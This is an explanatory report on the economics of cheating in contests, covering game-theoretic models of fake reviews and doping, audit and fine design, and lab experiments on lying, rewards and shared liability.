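# How incentives can make honesty pay in contests

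## Why dishonesty pays in a contest, and what an offset must do

In economics, a contest is a situation in which participants spend effort or money to win a prize, or a share of one, at each other's expense. Examples include sports matches, elections, researchers competing for space in a few leading journals, and two firms competing for the same customers. Participants do not get their effort back if they lose, so they value anything that makes the same effort count for more, and dishonesty often does. An athlete who dopes or a company that falsifies a safety test gets further on the same work than an honest rival, who bears the loss.

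Economists and game theorists have proposed several mechanisms to cancel this advantage. Organisers can audit contestants and fine the cheats, or pay the honest ones. They can offer money to whoever exposes a lie, or require speakers to stake money on their claims. Some rules make truthful reports the most profitable, and some procedures for settling disputes favour the side that is telling the truth. When people deal with one another repeatedly, a good reputation can be worth more than one dishonest win. These mechanisms change how much people gain from honesty and dishonesty, and don't depend on making anyone more virtuous. Organisers need to know how much a cheat stands to gain to judge whether the change is large enough.

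### A model of cheating

Two cafés on the same street share the lunch trade. Each owner spends money on advertising, and her share of the trade grows with her share of the street's advertising. Either owner can also buy fake reviews, which make every pound of her advertising twice as persuasive. Fake reviews would win her customers from an honest rival, and she needs them to keep level with a rival who already buys them. She is therefore better off with them whatever her rival does, and the same is true for him. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when no participant gains by departing from it alone. Here it is an equilibrium for both owners to buy fake reviews but not for both to stay honest, although the cafés sell the same total number of lunches either way.

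Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, gave this kind of situation a compact mathematical form. They wrote their model for teams in which a manager may share the fine, and tested it on such teams in the laboratory; without the managers it becomes a model of two single contestants. The prize is worth 1, so every other sum is a fraction of the prize. If the contestants spend efforts e₁ and e₂, the first contestant's share of the prize is

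θ₁e₁ / (θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂)

where θ is 1 for an honest contestant and δ for a cheat. The number δ, the cheating advantage, is the factor by which cheating multiplies the effect of effort. For the fake reviews δ = 2. An audit, meaning a check that reveals whether a contestant was honest, catches a cheat with probability p, and the cheat then pays a fine f. A contestant's payoff is her share of the prize, minus her effort, minus the expected penalty pf if she cheats.

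The contestants first decide whether to cheat. Each then sees what the other has decided, and both choose their efforts. The way to solve such a game is to start from the end. Extra effort is worth making until the next unit of it brings in exactly one more unit of prize, which for the first contestant happens when

θ₁θ₂e₂ / (θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂)² = 1.

For the second contestant the condition is the same except that e₁ replaces e₂ on top of the fraction. Both conditions can hold only if e₁ = e₂, so a cheat and an honest rival work equally hard, and each spends θ₁θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂)². With equal efforts the first contestant's share is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂). Subtracting her effort leaves

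(θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂))²

from which a cheat must still subtract pf.

With δ = 2, two honest contestants each exert an effort of 0.25 and take half the prize, so each nets 0.25. A lone cheat exerts 0.222, takes two-thirds of the prize and nets 0.444. The honest rival exerts the same effort, takes a third and nets 0.111. Two cheats are evenly matched again and net 0.25 each.

| Payoff before any penalty (δ = 2) | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
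|---|---|---|
| Contestant is honest | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| Contestant cheats | 0.444 | 0.250 |
| Gain from cheating | 0.194 | 0.139 |

Both gains are positive, so without penalties both contestants cheat. Their advantages cancel, and each ends up with the 0.25 she would have had if neither cheated. A contestant who stays honest while the other cheats loses more than half of her payoff.

Cheating is worth less against another cheat than against an honest rival, and the difference is entirely due to effort. In either case, cheating adds one-sixth of the prize to the cheat's share, raising it from a half to two-thirds against an honest rival and from a third to a half against another cheat. But people work hardest in an even contest. Cheating against an honest rival makes the contest lopsided, so both sides ease off and the cheat exerts 0.028 less effort. Cheating against another cheat makes a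 lopsided contest even, so the cheat exerts 0.028 more effort.

This part of the calculation assumes that each contestant can see whether the other has cheated. Wu and Bayer defend this assumption by noting that doping often changes an athlete's body and that implausibly good results arouse suspicion. The assumption seems less safe for fake reviews. If the honest rival suspects nothing and keeps spending 0.25, the lone cheat's best payoff is about 0.418 instead of 0.444. Secrecy therefore makes cheating slightly less profitable in this model, before any penalty, because an unsuspecting rival does not ease off.

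The size of δ matters much more. In general the gain from cheating against an honest rival is

(δ − 1)(3δ + 1) / 4(1 + δ)².

When cheating makes effort 10% more effective (δ = 1.1), the gain is 0.024 of the prize. At δ = 3, it is 0.313. The gain stays below 0.75 however powerful the cheating is, because the contestant already had 0.25 by being honest.

### How large a penalty has to be

The usual economic account of deterrence goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders can have the same basic motives as other people but stand to gain or lose different amounts. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average outcome, so how strongly a punishment deters them depends on its probability multiplied by its size.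 A one-in-four chance of losing 0.4 deters them exactly as much as a one-in-two chance of losing 0.2.

In the contest with δ = 2, an expected penalty of 0.194 is just enough to keep both contestants honest. This equals the gain from cheating against an honest rival, which is the kind of rival each contestant faces when both are honest. If audits catch one cheat in four, the fine must be 0.78 of the prize. If δ rises above about 2.41, the fine must exceed the prize at the same audit rate.

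A smaller penalty can leave both contestants poorer without changing what either of them does. If pf is 0.1, each contestant still does better by cheating, whether or not the rival cheats. Both therefore cheat, and each ends up with 0.15, whereas two honest contestants would each have had 0.25.

The result changes again when pf is between 0.139 and 0.194. At pf = 0.167, for example, a lone cheat gets 0.278 and would get only 0.25 by turning honest, so she keeps cheating. Her honest rival gets 0.111 but would get 0.083 if he cheated too, so he stays honest. In these pure-strategy equilibria, where neither contestant randomises, exactly one cheats, and the model doesn't determine which. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise, and at this penalty each cheats half the time. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.167 therefore halves cheating on average, but in the pure-strategy equilibria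 the honest contestant always faces a cheat.

So far only the product pf has mattered, which is convenient for an organiser because catching people costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best with a very small chance of a very large punishment. When offenders are not risk-neutral, the mix of p and f also matters. Raising p and cutting f by the same percentage leaves the expected penalty unchanged, but it strengthens deterrence for people who like risk and weakens it for people who dislike it. Becker noted a widespread view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters better than its severity. In his framework, this implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. In a contest, the size of the punishment may also be limited. If the organiser can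 take back only the prize, f cannot exceed 1, so with δ = 2 audits must catch at least 19 per cent of cheats.

The problem gets worse as the number of players grows. Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions*, analysed a contest in which many players compete for a fixed number of prizes. Each player privately learns how good her entry is, then either submits it as it is or manipulates it. Manipulation may improve the entry or spoil it, and can make it worse on average. A winner who manipulated can also lose most of the prize, while losers get nothing whether or not they manipulated. Lagziel and Lehrer proved that with enough players, everybody manipulates in equilibrium.

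Their explanation begins with the weakest players. Someone who would lose anyway risks nothing by manipulating and gains a small chance of winning. As the field grows, an honest win becomes unlikely for middling players too, and eventually for the strongest, so they have the same reason to manipulate. The proof assumes that a manipulating winner keeps some of the prize on average and that any penalties for losers are small. An organiser who checks only the winners, and lets manipulators keep part of the prize, will therefore struggle to prevent manipulation in a crowded field. Lagziel and Lehrer doubt that harsher rules would help much, because contestants choose their manipulations after the rules are set and can pick ones that the rules punish lightly.

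### The cost of lying

Most people are probably reluctant to lie even when there is no penalty, which this report has ignored so far. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled data from 90 studies based on one simple experiment. A participant rolls a die or flips a coin in private, reports the result, and receives more money for a higher report. No one can show that any particular report is false, so a person who cared only about money would always claim the best outcome. But the researchers know how often each outcome should come up, so they can judge the reports of a group.

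The pooled data cover 429 versions of the experiment and more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the maximum, the average was 0.234. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a die that pays its face value in dollars, 0.234 corresponds to about $4.09 a roll, compared with $3.50 if everyone reports honestly and $6 if everyone claims the maximum. The amount at stake made almost no difference, although the largest possible gain was some 500 times the smallest, and people who reported repeatedly did not lie more over time. Many who lied seem to have lied by less than they could, since in most versions with six outcomes, participants claimed the second-best result more often than chance would produce it.

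Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with about 1,600 participants to find out why. In one, people drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. When 10 per cent of the chips were worth £10, 45 per cent of participants claimed to have drawn one; when 60 per cent were, 87 per cent did. Some of that rise came from more people actually drawing £10 chips. But if nobody lied downwards, the proportion of people with a £4 chip who claimed £10 also rose, from 39 to 67 per cent, which is hard to explain if only a fixed dislike of lying holds people back. A claim of £10 attracts less suspicion when £10 chips are common. In another version, the researchers could see the true draw, and over-reporting fell. Of the many explanations they formalised, the two that fitted all the results both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

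Conscience can be added to the contest model as a cost c, again measured as a fraction of the prize, which a contestant bears when she cheats even if no audit catches her. She then cheats only if the gain exceeds pf + c. With δ = 2 and c = 0.05, an expected penalty of 0.144 keeps her honest against an honest rival, and with c = 0.2 she needs no penalty at all. But people differ in c. A contestant with c = 0.2 stays honest even against a rival with c = 0, who cheats and keeps the advantage, collecting 0.444 to her 0.111.

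It is also unclear how far the die-roll evidence applies to contests. In all the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, a participant's pay did not depend on what others did, and the stakes were at most about $50. And researchers cannot tell from the data what share of participants lied, because a person who reports a six may have rolled one.

Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, compared the two settings directly. Their 196 participants, all university students, had five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and then marked their own work and reported how many they had solved. In the first round everybody earned €0.30 for each problem reported. In the second round one group of 50 continued on those terms. Another group of 50 had to compete in pairs, where the person who reported more earned €0.50 a problem and the other €0.10.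 The researchers took away each round's pens so that nobody could alter the answers afterwards, and counted the correct ones once everyone had left. (A third group could choose between the two schemes, and a person's dishonesty in the first round did not predict the choice.)

People on the fixed rate overstated their results by 0.72 problems on average, compared with 5.04 in the imposed contest. Nearly all of the difference came from those who thought themselves weaker than the others. They added 9.58 problems to the roughly 16 they had solved, while those who thought themselves stronger added 0.85. On the fixed rate, the two groups lied about equally little. This resembles Lagziel and Lehrer's reasoning, in which dishonesty starts with those who expect to lose. Money may explain part of the pattern, though. For someone who had solved 20 problems, a lie large enough to change the winner raised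 the payment from €2 to more than €10, whereas one extra problem on the fixed rate was worth 30 cents.

Over-reporting in the contest also rose with a person's taste for risk and with the amount of lying she expected from others. The effect of expectations seems to conflict with the contest model, in which cheating is worth less against a rival who cheats. The form of the prize may explain this. Where the higher report wins outright, only someone who exaggerates too can beat a rival who exaggerates by ten problems, while in a contest for shares an honest contestant always keeps something. Another possibility, which Dutcher and colleagues could not rule out, is that lying bothers people less when they think everyone does it. But expectations had no clear effect on over-reporting under the fixed rate in their second round, and when Abeler and colleagues shifted people's beliefs about what others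 reported, behaviour did not change. The competition itself therefore seems to matter. If so, a penalty that the model predicts will leave only one contestant cheating may still leave two.

These results come from a working paper with 50 people in the imposed contest, and participants stated their beliefs about others only after making their own reports. Dutcher and colleagues describe a similar 2015 study by Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan that found very little difference in lying between a fixed rate and an imposed contest. The tasks differed, since half of the puzzles in the 2015 study had no solution, which may have annoyed people into lying under both schemes. Even so, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

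### What an offset must do

An offset is any change in payoffs that cancels what a participant would gain by being dishonest. In the terms of the model, honesty is the better strategy when

gain from cheating ≤ pf + c + (what the honest receive − what cheats receive),

where the bracket stands for any additional payments to the contestants, apart from the prize and the fine.

An organiser can change this inequality in four ways. She can reduce the gain from cheating, either by making the dishonest method less effective, which lowers δ, or by making less of the payment depend on beating a rival. She can also penalise cheats, pay honest contestants, or make honesty credible, so that customers, voters or judges recognise honest contestants and favour them. In the model, this last method raises an honest contestant's θ above 1. The shares depend only on the ratio between the two contestants'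 θ, so an honest café owner has nothing to gain from cheating if her verified reviews are as persuasive as her rival's fake ones.

Dishonest contestants will also try to collect any reward for honesty. If the organiser pays a bonus R to every contestant who declares herself honest, a cheat will make the declaration too. The payoffs from honesty and cheating both rise by R, so the gain from cheating is still 0.194. If an audit catches one cheat in four and withholds the bonus, a cheat still expects to collect three-quarters of it. Cheating then reduces her expected bonus by only a quarter of R, so R has to be 0.78 to offset the gain. The fine has to be the same size, but the organiser pays the bonus, and with two honest contestants she pays 1.56 to protect a prize of 1.

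The organiser needs separation, meaning an offer that only honest contestants gain by taking. Suppose that anyone who claims the bonus must also stake a bond, which she loses if the audit shows that she cheated. With a bonus of 0.20 and a bond B, an honest contestant who claims gains 0.20. A cheat who claims gets the bonus three times in four and loses the bond once in four, so she expects 0.15 − B/4. If B is larger than 0.60, this is negative and she does better not to claim. The honest contestant then has 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, compared with 0.444 for the lone cheat, and the organiser pays out 0.40 instead of 1.56.

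Even with separation, a cheat must stand to lose 0.78 when audits catch one cheat in four, the same amount as with a fine. The smallest bonus that works is 0.194, and it needs a bond of 0.583 to reach that total. The bond only changes who puts up the money, and it does not help anyone who cannot afford to stake more than half the value of the prize.

Audits also make mistakes. If the check wrongly flags one honest contestant in twenty, an honest person who stakes a bond of 0.60 for a bonus of 0.20 expects to gain only 0.16, which no longer covers the temptation of 0.194. The organiser can correct this by raising the bonus to about 0.24 and the bond to about 0.73. As the error rate rises, the bond starts to deter honest contestants as well as cheats. If the check flags both equally often, no combination of bonus and bond can separate them.

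## Audits, fines and forfeited prizes

How much a contestant gains by cheating depends on whether her rivals cheat, as it did for the two cafés, whereas a passenger who dodges a train fare saves the same amount whether or not the others have paid. If the punishment is the loss of the prize, her rivals' cheating also affects how much she stands to lose. Curry and Mongrain (2007) pointed out in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* that the same rules may therefore have several equilibria. Contestants may all stay honest because they expect their rivals to be honest, or all cheat because they expect their rivals to cheat.

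Suppose two equally good athletes compete for a single prize worth 1. Each wins half the time if both are honest or both cheat, and a lone cheat wins with probability 0.7. The organiser audits the winner with probability 0.3. The audit is always accurate, and a winner who cheated forfeits the prize. If her rival is honest, an athlete who cheats can expect to win and keep 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 on average, slightly less than the 0.50 she would get by being honest. If her rival cheats, she can expect 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 by cheating and 0.30 by being honest.

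| Payoff | Rival is honest | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant cheats | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Contestant is honest, nobody receives a forfeited prize | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Contestant is honest, a clean rival receives it | 0.50 | 0.51 |

If nobody receives the forfeited prize, everyone being honest and everyone cheating are both equilibria. Cheating raises a contestant's chance of finishing first by 0.20 whether or not her rival cheats. But only a winner can forfeit the prize, and a cheat wins less often against another cheat, so her expected forfeit falls from 0.21 to 0.15 when her rival also cheats, which makes cheating more attractive. In the café contest, where the fine did not depend on the result, a rival's cheating made it less attractive to cheat.

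The honest equilibrium is also fragile, because an athlete does better by cheating if she thinks the chance that her rival will cheat is more than one in six.

### Passing the prize to a clean rival

Now suppose the organiser offers a forfeited prize to the runner-up, after auditing her too. An honest athlete with a cheating rival wins outright with probability 0.30 and inherits the prize with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, for a total of 0.51. Cheating against a cheat still yields 0.35, because a cheat who finishes second fails the audit. Honesty is now better whatever the rival does, so all-cheating is no longer an equilibrium.

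Curry and Mongrain found more generally that giving first prize to the best performer who did not cheat reduces both the problem of multiple equilibria and the monitoring needed to keep contestants honest. In the example, if forfeited prizes went to nobody, the organiser would have to audit 40 per cent of winners to rule out the all-cheating equilibrium. If the prizes are re-awarded, auditing 29 per cent is enough to make honesty the better choice in every case.

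Most of the benefit depends on auditing the runner-up. If the organiser gives her the prize without an audit, one of two cheats always wins it, so cheating against a cheat yields 0.50 and honesty is ahead by only 0.01.

Curry and Mongrain also showed that organisers can save on monitoring by auditing winners more than losers. With three audits for every ten contests, a lone cheat gets 0.49 on average if the organiser audits only winners, and 0.595 if she splits the audits equally between winners and losers. The cheat gets more under the equal split because half the audits are spent on losers, who have no prize to forfeit.

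Curry and Mongrain also suggested changing the prizes. The published version of their paper contrasts this with the traditional model of law enforcement, which relies on monitoring and sanctions. Suppose the organiser splits the prize into 0.80 for the winner and 0.20 for the loser, and a disqualified winner gets neither. Auditing 21 per cent of winners is then enough to keep an athlete honest against an honest rival, compared with 29 per cent when the winner takes everything. But a smaller gap between winning and losing may also give contestants less reason to work hard. Leadbetter (2020), in *Doping in Sport*, found that winner-take-all prizes produce the most effort when the organiser can monitor contestants and the most cheating when she can't.

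### Auditing everyone or no one

An organiser can use a separate random draw for each contestant to decide whom to audit, or a single draw to decide whether to audit everyone. Gilpatric compared these methods in 2011 for a tournament between two equal players. According to Wu and Bayer's summary of his results, the single draw deters cheating better.

The athletes' contest suggests one reason. If the organiser audits each athlete independently with probability 0.3 and passes any forfeited prize to the other, a cheat can escape the audit and collect the prize her cheating rival forfeits. Cheating against a cheat then yields 0.455. If a single draw covers both athletes, either both cheats are disqualified or neither is, and cheating yields 0.35. The average number of audits is the same, and honesty against a cheat yields 0.51 under both methods.

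*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) extends the comparison to contests where one player starts ahead, and again favours linked audits. It also shows that the leader has the stronger incentive to cheat when audits are rare, but the trailing player does when they are frequent. A likely reason is that the leader has more to forfeit. An organiser can therefore deter everyone more cheaply by basing audit rates on players' starting positions or final ranks than by auditing all players equally.

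### Fines for winners and losers

Audit errors make it harder to set a fine, because the fine has to deter cheats without driving honest contestants away. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, studied this problem for two athletes of unequal talent who decide in secret whether to dope. A positive test disqualifies an athlete, and the rival wins if he or she tests negative. Berentsen compared fines that depend on finishing position with the International Olympic Committee's approach at the time, which punished winners and losers equally. The IOC's 1999 proposals for first offences involving the more serious substances included fines of up to $100,000 and suspensions of up to two years.

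Suppose the underdog wins one contest in ten when both athletes are clean and four in ten when only she dopes. The test catches 20 per cent of dopers but also flags 10 per cent of clean athletes. After disqualifications but before any fine, her expected winnings are 0.171 of the prize if she is clean and 0.368 if she dopes. Doping raises her chance of being fined by only 10 percentage points, so the fine must be at least 1.97 times the prize to deter her. But she also has a 10 per cent chance of being fined when she is clean, so any fine above 1.71 times the prize leaves her worse off than not entering, even if she never dopes.

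Now suppose that only an athlete who finished first pays the fine. The underdog finishes first and fails the test in 1 contest in 100 if she is clean and 8 in 100 if she dopes. With a fine of three prizes, she is left with an average of 0.141 prizes if she is clean and 0.128 if she dopes, so she enters and stays clean. If doping would raise the favourite's chance of finishing first from 0.90 to 0.95, he also does better by staying clean.

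Berentsen proved that a fine on winners alone can support a no-doping equilibrium for all the talents, drugs and test accuracies in his model, with both athletes still willing to compete. No fine that is the same for winners and losers can do this. Fines that depend on rank also let the organiser run fewer tests, if the organiser can raise the winner's penalty. If the law caps penalties, dropping the loser's fine saves tests only in some cases. O'Sullivan, in *Asymmetric Doping Effects and Sanctions in Sporting Contests*, derived a related scheme in which each athlete's sanction is the same proportion of the prize.

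Raising a fine that is the same for both athletes can lead one of them to start doping again. In one set of Berentsen's cases, both athletes dope when the fine is low, and the underdog stops first as it rises. At higher fines both randomise, and every increase makes the favourite less likely to dope and the underdog more likely. At still higher fines only the underdog dopes, and eventually neither does. Berentsen attributes this pattern to disqualification, which gives a weak athlete a chance of winning that she would not otherwise have. *Cheating in contests* (2016) also finds that closer monitoring or a smaller prize may increase doping if drugs can replace legal effort.

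Ryvkin (2013), in *Contests With Doping*, showed that under fairly general conditions, the rate of random testing needed to prevent doping rises with the number of contestants. Suppose all contestants are equally good, a lone cheat is twice as likely to win as any one honest rival, and a failed test means expulsion. The organiser must then test 25 per cent of contestants when there are two, 45 per cent when there are ten and 49.5 per cent when there are a hundred. The rate rises because cheating increases a contestant's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds when there are two contestants, but almost doubles it when there are a hundred.

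Ryvkin also found that adding even a small penalty to expulsion makes testing more effective, especially in large contests. With a hundred contestants in the example, a fine of 1 per cent of the prize reduces the necessary testing rate from 49.5 to 33 per cent. With two contestants, the reduction is only from 25 to 24.6 per cent. The fine has more effect in the larger contest because it equals an honest contestant's expected winnings, which are just 1 per cent of the prize.

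For a given testing rate, the fine needed to make honesty pay can rise and then fall as the number of contestants grows. If the organiser tests 30 per cent of contestants, she needs no fine when there are two contestants, a fine of 0.11 of the prize when there are five, and 0.013 of the prize when there are a hundred.

These small fines apply to losers as well as winners, which seems to conflict with Berentsen's advice to spare the losers. The choice is partly between more tests and larger fines. Testing 30 per cent of a hundred contestants takes 30 tests. Testing only the winner with the same probability takes an average of 0.3 tests per contest, but the fine has to rise from 0.013 to 0.65 of the prize.

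This calculation also assumes equally good contestants. A fine on winners alone would have to exceed 2.3 times the prize to deter the weakest players in Lagziel and Lehrer's crowded contests. When many contestants have little chance of winning, fining the losers too may be easier, as long as the tests rarely flag honest people.

### When a coach or manager gains from cheating

A fine may also fall on the wrong person. Coaches, team doctors and company managers can influence the decision to cheat and share in the gains, while only the contestant is punished. In Australian football's 2012 Essendon scandal, for example, coaching staff and sports scientists ran a supplements programme that included substances the authorities later deemed illegal. Wu and Bayer used their contest model to ask whether making the manager pay part of the fine would help.

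In their experiment, two teams competed for shares of a 90-unit prize. Each team had a contestant and a manager. The contestant chose the effort, paid for it and kept two-thirds of the team's winnings, and the manager received the other third. Both stated whether they wanted to cheat, and a random draw decided whose choice counted. Cheating doubled the effect of effort (δ = 2), and audits caught a cheating team with probability 0.25. The fine was 65 or 55 units. In some sessions the contestant paid all of it, and in others the manager paid a third.

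As in the café contest, cheating always adds one-sixth of the prize to the cheating side's share, and this gain is worth 5 units to the manager. A manager who pays none of the fine should therefore always want to cheat. If he pays a third of it, he should cheat only when the fine is low, because his expected cost is 4.58 units at the low fine and 5.42 at the high one.

Sharing the fine has the opposite effect on the contestant and should make her more likely to cheat. She can gain at most 11.67 units from cheating, after allowing for the change in effort. The full fine has an expected cost of 16.25 units at the high level and 13.75 at the low level, so she should stay honest. If she pays two-thirds of it, the expected cost falls to 10.83 or 9.17 units, and in equilibrium one of the two contestants, on average, should cheat. Sharing the high fine should still cut the overall rate of cheating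 from 50 to 25 per cent, because both managers stop. With the low fine, both managers should keep cheating, so sharing should raise the rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

Wu and Bayer tested this with 248 participants at the University of Adelaide. Each person kept the same role, and the same two teams met for 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of choices in favour of cheating.

| Who pays the fine | Contestants | Managers | Overall | Predicted overall |
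|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contestant alone, fine of 65 | 41.7 | 80.3 | 61.0 | 50 |
| Shared, fine of 65 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 25 |
| Contestant alone, fine of 55 | 44.6 | 80.1 | 62.4 | 50 |
| Shared, fine of 55 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 75 |

Sharing the fine made managers less willing to cheat and contestants more willing, as the theory predicted for the high fine. At the low fine, managers also held back, even though cheating was still profitable. This cancelled out the increase among contestants, so the predicted rise in overall cheating did not occur.

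Managers may have hardly distinguished between the two fines because so little money was at stake. A manager who shared the fine could expect to lose 0.42 units a round by cheating under the high fine and gain 0.42 under the low one, which was about four Australian cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Wu and Bayer later added sessions with a fine of 40, where a manager who shared it could still expect to gain 1.67 units a round by cheating. The theory predicted that sharing this fine would raise cheating from 50 to 100 per cent. The observed rates were 58 per cent when the contestant paid alone and 63 per cent when the team shared the fine, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is better evidence against the prediction that sharing the fine backfires, though the incentive was still only about 17 cents a round.

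The evidence that sharing a high fine helps is also fairly weak. Sharing the fine made no clear difference to overall cheating in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, the estimated cheating rate was 10.9 percentage points lower with a shared fine, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.073). The result was clearer for teams in which neither member wanted to cheat. In those later rounds, they made up an estimated 35 per cent of teams with a shared high fine, significantly more than under any of the other three arrangements.

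People also departed from the theory when only the contestant paid the fine. About a fifth of managers' choices were against cheating, although it could not cost them anything, and more than two-fifths of contestants' choices were for cheating, although the expected fine exceeded the gain. Reluctance to cheat could explain the managers' behaviour but not the contestants'. Wu and Bayer conclude that organisers can extend liability to managers without first working out whether the fine is high enough. Their results suggest that sharing a fine is unlikely to do much harm, but the size of any benefit remains uncertain.

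### Late detection in sport

Sports authorities already give forfeited prizes to other competitors. When Ben Johnson tested positive for an anabolic steroid after winning the 100 metres at the 1988 Olympics, officials soon gave his gold medal to the runner-up, Carl Lewis. But tests often lag behind new drugs, so authorities may retest stored samples years later.

Delay reduces both what a clean rival gains from a re-awarded prize and what a cheat loses. In the two-athlete example, if the cheat's loss stays the same, honesty remains the better response to a cheat as long as a late prize is worth at least 24 per cent of a prompt one. A small reduction in the cheat's loss matters more. If late detection lets her keep even 5 per cent of the prize's value, perhaps through sponsorship she has already spent, cheating against an honest rival yields slightly more than 0.50 and the honest equilibrium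 disappears. The organiser can restore it by auditing more. At an audit rate of 40 per cent, the equilibrium holds even if a cheat keeps up to 29 per cent of the value.

These thresholds come from an example in which honesty was only just the better strategy. They are hard to estimate for a real sport because cheats act in secret. *Three Essays on Unethical Behaviour and Deterrence Mechanisms in Contests* (Wu, 2019) gives the resulting lack of reliable field data as a reason for using laboratory experiments.

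Bans have a similar weakness, since an athlete about to retire has little future income to lose. Wu proposes a compulsory fund to address this. Athletes would pay in part of their prize and sponsorship money, and could withdraw it only after retiring and only if they had never been found guilty of doping. The money would remain at risk while detection methods improved. In a laboratory contest between three players of differing ability, Wu compared the fund with fines, bans and no penalty at all. The fund did well against the usual sanctions, both in preventing doping and in the quality of the contests. But a laboratory session cannot reproduce a wait of many years, and some athletes may care much less about distant money than about winning now.

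Finding a clean athlete to receive the prize can also be difficult. Leadbetter notes that in the Tours de France from 1998 to 2006, no rider who has never been implicated in doping finished higher than fourth. An organiser re-awarding one of those titles might have had to look far down the results, and a clean rider in tenth place could not have counted on much compensation. Never having been implicated is also weaker evidence that a rider was clean than passing a reliable test.

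All these schemes need an organiser who keeps testing. If tests deterred everyone, they would find nothing, and the organiser might cut them to save money, which would make doping profitable again. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) describe earlier models in which the testing body makes this choice strategically. Those models have no equilibrium in which everyone is certain to stay clean, and they predict an intermediate level of doping.

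Testers may also help contestants cheat. Leadbetter cites the 2016 McLaren Report, which found that Russia's sports ministry, its security service and Moscow's accredited anti-doping laboratory had conspired to protect doped athletes between 2011 and 2015. By a conservative estimate, they concealed 643 positive tests.

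## Rewards and head starts for the honest

An honest contestant usually gets nothing for passing an audit, but the organiser could reward her. Suppose the organiser audits each contestant with probability p and gives a reward r, measured as a fraction of the prize, to anyone the audit shows to be honest. Honesty then earns an extra pr on average, just as a fine f makes cheating cost pf on average. A risk-neutral contestant compares only average payoffs, so a reward and a fine of the same size have the same effect on her choice. With δ = 2 and a one-in-four chance of an audit, honesty pays if either the reward or the fine is 0.78 of the prize.

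A fine that deters everyone costs the organiser nothing beyond the audits, whereas the reward costs her 0.39 per contest, because two honest contestants each expect to collect 0.194. That is a quarter of what the bonus for declaring oneself honest would cost, because the organiser pays only contestants who pass an audit. A reward can also influence contestants whom penalties hardly affect. A contestant who expects to lose has no prize to forfeit and may be too poor to pay a fine, but she would still lose the chance of a reward by cheating.

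The equivalence does not hold for a risk-averse contestant. She minds losing 0.78 more than she would enjoy gaining it, so the fine has more effect on her.

### An experiment with rewards and fines

Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested whether people respond equally to rewards and punishments. Participants on Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saw the result of what was in effect a coin flip and reported it. Without an audit, reporting one result paid $0.50 and reporting the other paid $1, so the 815 people who saw the low-paying result could gain by misreporting it. An audit would reveal the true result, and they knew how likely one was and what would happen if it took place.

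Henderson adjusted the basic payments to make the comparison fair. Honesty was worth $0.60 on average and lying $1, whether people faced a 10 per cent chance of a $1 fine, a 10 per cent chance of a $1 reward or a 1 per cent chance of a $10 reward. The p-values in the table compare each group with the people who faced no audit.

| Consequence of an audit | Chance of an audit | Cheated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
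| No audit | 0 | 23.8% | |
| $1 fine for lying | 1% | 15.4% | 0.10 |
| $1 fine for lying | 10% | 10.5% | below 0.01 |
| $1 reward for honesty | 1% | 27.1% | 0.42 |
| $1 reward for honesty | 10% | 34.1% | 0.07 |
| $10 reward for honesty | 1% | 15.7% | 0.13 |
| $10 reward for honesty, $1 fine for lying | 1% | 6.8% | below 0.01 |

Only the 10 per cent chance of a fine and the combination of a $10 reward with a fine reduced cheating significantly at the 0.05 level. Cheating rose with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 reward and fell with the $10 reward alone, but neither change was statistically significant. At an audit rate of 10 per cent, however, people offered $1 for honesty cheated more than three times as often as people threatened with a $1 fine (p < 0.01). The gap at an audit rate of 1 per cent was smaller but also significant (p = 0.03).

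The amounts of money explain little of this. Lying still paid about 40 cents more than honesty in the groups with the strongest incentives, so anyone who cared only about money should have lied in every group. The incentives should have changed the behaviour only of people who would give up 40 cents, but not 50, to avoid lying. Henderson suggests that people may fear punishment in itself, or be more used to punishments for bad behaviour than to payments for good behaviour. Neither idea explains why $1 seemed to backfire when $10 did not. Henderson also points to a similar pattern in a 2003 bargaining experiment by Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, where rewards alone were ineffective, punishments alone worked, and the combination worked best.

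How much a reward adds to a fine is less certain. Henderson reports significantly less cheating with the combination (7 cheats out of 103) than with a 10 per cent chance of a fine alone (13 out of 124), but these counts give a p-value of about 0.33. Henderson probably meant the 1 per cent chance of a fine, because the reported test result matches that comparison. That comparison is still useful because the audit rate and the fine were the same in both groups. Adding the $10 reward cut cheating from 15.4 to 6.8 per cent (p = 0.04).

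Players in the game had no rivals, so nobody lost anything by staying honest while others lied. Dutcher and colleagues found much more over-reporting when people competed. A reward that keeps someone honest when playing alone may be too small for someone who fears losing to a cheat.

### Head starts and handicaps

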